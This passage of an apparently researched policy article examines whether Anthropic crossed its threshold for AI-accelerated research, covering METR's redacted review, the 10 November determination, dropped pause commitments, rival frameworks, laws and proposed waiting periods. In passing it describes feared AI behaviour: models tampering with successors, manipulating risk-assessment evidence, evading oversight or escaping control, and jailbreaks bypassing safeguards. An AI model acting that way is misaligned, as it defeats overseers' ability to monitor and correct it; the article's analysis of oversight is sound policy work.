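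They are less convincing for figures about the pace itself. According to Boston 25 News, the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A competitor would learn little about how to train a better model from knowing that Anthropic was progressing 1.8 or 2.3 times as fast as before. It might learn how good Anthropic's next model was likely to be, which is a commercial secret. But because the threshold is defined by pace, this figure matters most for judging whether Anthropic has crossed it.

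The redactions could bias the public's view in either direction. A company about to sell shares might want to hide evidence that its safety threshold was close. It might equally want investors to believe that its research was accelerating, and METR's published conclusion did not discourage that belief. METR saw the full evidence before reaching its conclusion, so the redactions mainly increase uncertainty for everyone else.

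A second independent group could get around the conflict by reading the full report and saying whether it agreed with METR. This would reveal no more to competitors than METR's own work did, and it would show whether the conclusion depended on one team's interpretation. thezvi supports a more forceful proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Do METR's findings meet the policy's definition?

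The policy sets out two ways to cross the threshold. METR's findings clearly don't satisfy the first, full substitution, because Anthropic's models could not yet do the work of its whole research staff. Anthropic did not claim that they could. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a 30 November essay in which Amodei still says AI cannot build its own successor, though he thinks it may soon be able to.

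The second route, dramatic acceleration, requires Anthropic to observe or expect double the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. METR's conclusion about well-specified tasks covers only some of those capabilities. If progress in the others has sped up less, the aggregate speedup is below a factor of 2. METR says it is more uncertain about broader and vaguer tasks, and the policy does not specify how much weight those tasks should have.

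The comparison also depends on what Anthropic's pace would have been without AI. To cross the threshold under the July version of the policy, the company must double both the fastest rate of progress it has observed over an extended period without much help from AI and the rate it would expect now without such help. METR's finding of about 2 meets the first test almost exactly, if March 2024 to October 2025 counts as a period without much help.

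The second test is harder to pass. Suppose the old rate was 1 and the present rate is 2. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other causes account for the remaining 0.2, so Anthropic would be progressing at a rate of 1.2 without AI. Its actual pace is only 1.7 times that. METR did not publish this calculation, but the same reasoning applies across the range of results it considered unsurprising:

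| Present pace, compared with the old one | Pace expected without AI | Acceleration over that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

With an AI share of 80%, Anthropic's pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to pass both tests. METR's two central estimates combined therefore fall short of the threshold, although the first alone seems to meet it. However, the 80% estimate is a rough judgement. AI was also already helping Anthropic's researchers during part of the earlier period, which would make the rate without AI lower than the table assumes and the acceleration due to AI higher.

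The remaining condition is that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that greater acceleration seems likely. METR's estimate of 80% easily supports the causal claim. METR also wrote that there was a substantial risk of further acceleration, since it had found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns. But a substantial risk can be less than 50%, so METR's wording does not quite establish that further acceleration seems likely.

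Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold. In the main text of her essay, she summarises the policy as requiring twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. METR's findings meet that test more easily than the other one. Her conclusion is reasonable under the easier test, but under the harder one it is less certain than she suggests.

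McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, leaving that question to the analysis the company had promised. He mentioned METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and METR's view that the pace of progress could by default accelerate further.

### The determination of 10 November

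Five days later, in its second prospectus amendment of the month, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It had previously warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the same filing, the company set a price range for shares worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Anthropic's research can't have changed much in the eight days between the two filings. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* interprets the determination as a reassessment of the risks from future systems, not necessarily a response to a technical discovery. METR's report may have affected the timing, since Anthropic could not easily have kept telling investors that the threshold might soon be met after a METR employee had publicly concluded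 that it already had been. But Anthropic had known about the evidence for weeks and may have been planning the change before the report came out.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, is weak evidence against the determination. Nobody can measure a rate of progress from a single model. The newest released model may also be weaker than the models helping Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic had finished training Model 4 by October, so a card about a released model could provide little evidence of what the company expected next.

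Anthropic can base its determination on forecasts because the policy covers both observed and expected doublings. Expecting a doubling also seems reasonable, since METR found that the pace was already about twice the old one, that some growth rates had recently risen, and that nothing was obviously about to slow progress. If AI's share of the acceleration rose from 80% to 90%, a pace of about 2.25 times the old rate would pass even the harder test. That pace is slightly above METR's central estimate but far above Ord's figure of 1.4.

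Some critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's warnings. Tech Trenches writes that AI companies have been describing their products as too dangerous since 2019, and that Anthropic is the only source for many claims about its own restraint. Saying that its research is speeding up does make a company's shares sound more valuable. But the same essay points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Meeting the threshold also calls for stronger safeguards, which Anthropic could have postponed by keeping the earlier wording. The motive is a good reason to want independent evidence. METR's assessment provides some, but mostly as a judgement that readers can't check.

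Future models will test the forecast. Between October 2026 and April 2027, Anthropic's best model would gain about 8 points on the AECI at the old rate, about 11 at Ord's rate, and about 15 or 16 at twice the old rate. A gain of 15 points without an unusually large training run would be hard to explain as another one-off jump. A gain of 8 would suggest that Anthropic had mistaken a temporary speedup for a lasting one. Outsiders can tell which happened only if Anthropic publishes scores for its unreleased models and the dates its staff began using them.

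## What is supposed to happen once the line is crossed?

Once Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated AI research, its policy calls for more security research, closer monitoring and more disclosure. It does not require the company to stop or slow down, although earlier versions could have. OpenAI's framework still provides for a halt at its highest level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a law that would let regulators stop any leading developer.

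### Anthropic's plan and its advice to everyone else

Anthropic plans to carry out one response to the threshold whatever its competitors do, and it recommends a stricter one for all leading developers.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Fund ambitious research projects on security | Security close to RAND's level SL4 |
| Misuse by insiders | Log all critical development work centrally and have AI search the logs | Controls that even the chief executive can't get around |
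| Models with dangerous goals | Assess models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings | A strong argument that models are unlikely to have such goals or act on them |
| Misuse by customers | Get better than outside testers at finding weaknesses in its safeguards | A strong argument that even state-backed teams would not become much more dangerous |

The two columns list different measures. Anthropic promises to do research on security, for example, but recommends that developers actually be secure. SL4, a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, means protection against theft by states.

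Anthropic makes the recommendation on insiders because employees may use models with fewer restrictions than customers do, and someone with enough access could alter a model. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may by then do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, so it recommends checking whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

Under Anthropic's logging plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", AI would search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with the published constitution for its models. This could catch a model tampering with its successor, unless the AI reading the logs has the same fault.

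At least one part of the plan is further along. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It was meant to match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such prompts. But the system covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

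### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives an almost unredacted copy and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days.

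METR's review of the August report was an early example. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. If they were right, the policy did not require that review.

This rule requires a review only when a particular model has crossed the threshold, but the determination of 10 November rested on expected future models. Anthropic could therefore be over the line without having a model that requires a review. It will probably seek reviews anyway, as it did in August. In the same filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

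### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy required safeguards at its thresholds. If the company could not put those safeguards in place in time, it had to pause development and deployment. At the lower threshold for AI research, the automation of an entry-level researcher's work, it also had to present an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic removed the requirements to pause and to present an affirmative case in the February rewrite.

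The old promise was weaker than many people thought. GovAI points to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, Anthropic would have urged the US government to act.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the risk to society depends on every developer. If it paused alone, it says, less careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. GovAI describes a second argument, that demanding requirements gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold. The November determination fits this argument, since Anthropic declared the threshold met when doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But a threshold also restrains the company less if reaching it has milder consequences.

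GovAI broadly accepts the change but worries that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. It argues that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act, whereas admitting high risk in a report while carrying on will not have the same effect. It also thinks Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for the most capable models.

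Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic says the industry column describes what it would take to keep risks low, so he concludes that anything less from Anthropic must be insufficient.

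The argument against a lone pause also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that speeds up its rivals by competing with them can't blame a pause for all the harm that a slower competitor does.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has, or is about to have, a model over the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay to match its competitors if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. The first promise will rarely apply, because leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, including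 any that publish little.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong security controls for a model that reaches the High level for self-improvement, as GPT-6.2 Astra has. At the Critical level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Of the three companies' current policies, this is the closest to Anthropic's old pause, but it applies only at a fivefold pace of progress or once a model is a superhuman researcher. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

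Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends particularly strong protection against theft for models that reach its capability levels for machine-learning research. It also extends safety reviews to large-scale use of such models inside the company. Internal use matters because a model can speed up research without being on sale.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use. But the law defines catastrophic risk by particular harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by AI, or a model escaping its developer's control, and a doubling in the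 pace of research is not one of them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. Neither law requires a developer to wait or seek permission before using a new model to build the next one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to describing the danger. It lists the ability to automate AI research among capabilities developers should consider, and treats AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI as a possible route to loss of control. Signing the code is voluntary, although the EU law behind it is binding. Signatories must submit their main report on a model by the time they put the model on the European market, so it could contribute to research for months before the report is due.

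A company's legal duties may also be tied to a different document from the one containing its main promises. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for its legal obligations, separate from its policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If that is right, the law may do little to enforce the policy's promises about internally deployed models, which matter most for automated research.

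Anthropic has asked for stricter laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* describes a June 2026 proposal that named automated research as one of four catastrophic risks and called for outside evaluation and fines linked to worldwide revenue. But an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would have overridden significant parts of state law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* contrasts that draft with Amodei's later view that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further.

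### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, an employees' open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" argued for slowing down. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. It proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry work together to control the pace, and cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

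The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. Trump considers AI vital to American interests, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The same report cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

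Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators* without waiting for others, and OpenAI made the same commitment. These evaluators are supposed to have access similar to an employee's, so they could notice a change in the pace of research before the next report. Anthropic says it has begun working with them, separately from METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

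On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law for leading developers with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Every leading developer would accept embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except through safety work.
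- Regulators could stop models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The last part would bring back much of the pause that Anthropic dropped, but would apply it to all its American competitors at once. That addresses Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within the United States. Amodei gives no figures for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. OpenAI's proposal, published hours later, relies on standards agreed among companies and gives government no specific role.

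### How much would a waiting period slow research?

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving capabilities.

At today's pace, a 14-day wait would make little difference. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 60 days, and each one makes research 1.3 times as fast as the last. If the laboratory works with the previous model for the first 14 days, it does about 5% less research over the 60 days than if it had used the new model from the start. If it waits the full 60 days, it does 23% less.

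The wait matters much more if AI shortens the time between models. A legal waiting period would set the kind of minimum generation time that, as Ord showed, rules out runaway growth to infinity. If training and testing took no time at all and each model doubled software efficiency, these would be the limits:

| Waiting period | Times a year a model could help build its successor | Most that efficiency could grow in a year |
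|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million times |
| 60 days | 6 | 64 times |
| 90 days | 4 | 16 times |

Growth would be slower in practice because training takes time. But the table shows why a 14-day wait would hardly restrain a fast feedback loop, while a 90-day wait might. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Claude would need only six more generations to get from the start of full recursive self-improvement to a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks. He thinks the only safe course is to stop.

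Even a long wait would be hard to enforce. A company could make many small upgrades and deny that any of them was "much more capable", or describe capabilities research as safety work. Regulators would need good access to internal records to detect either tactic, so enforcement would depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

### What Anthropic has done, and what critics want

Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says no incident prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

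A six-week delay is significant when competitors are only months behind, and it shows that Anthropic can accept some delay without a law requiring it. But its researchers can keep looking for better methods during the delay, so the January run may recover part of the lost time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That could protect the public, but it would not slow the feedback loop if the company kept using those models in its own research.

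Some of Amodei's critics think he wants too much regulation. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials with power over AI, and that rules for companies with large legal teams would protect the incumbents. Others want much more regulation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would recognise that situation if it arose.

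Congress could obtain METR's full report through the subpoena Kelsey Piper has proposed, as thezvi recommends. Existing official inquiries concern matters other than the acceleration. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October over safety incidents and consumer protection. A letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office asks Anthropic to publish METR's full findings on three hacking incidents.

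A congressional committee could read the report in private. This would reduce the risk of helping Anthropic's competitors but not remove it, because the report could still leak. Lawmakers would learn most from the forecasts for future models, which are directly relevant to the November determination. METR lists these forecasts among the material it could not share.
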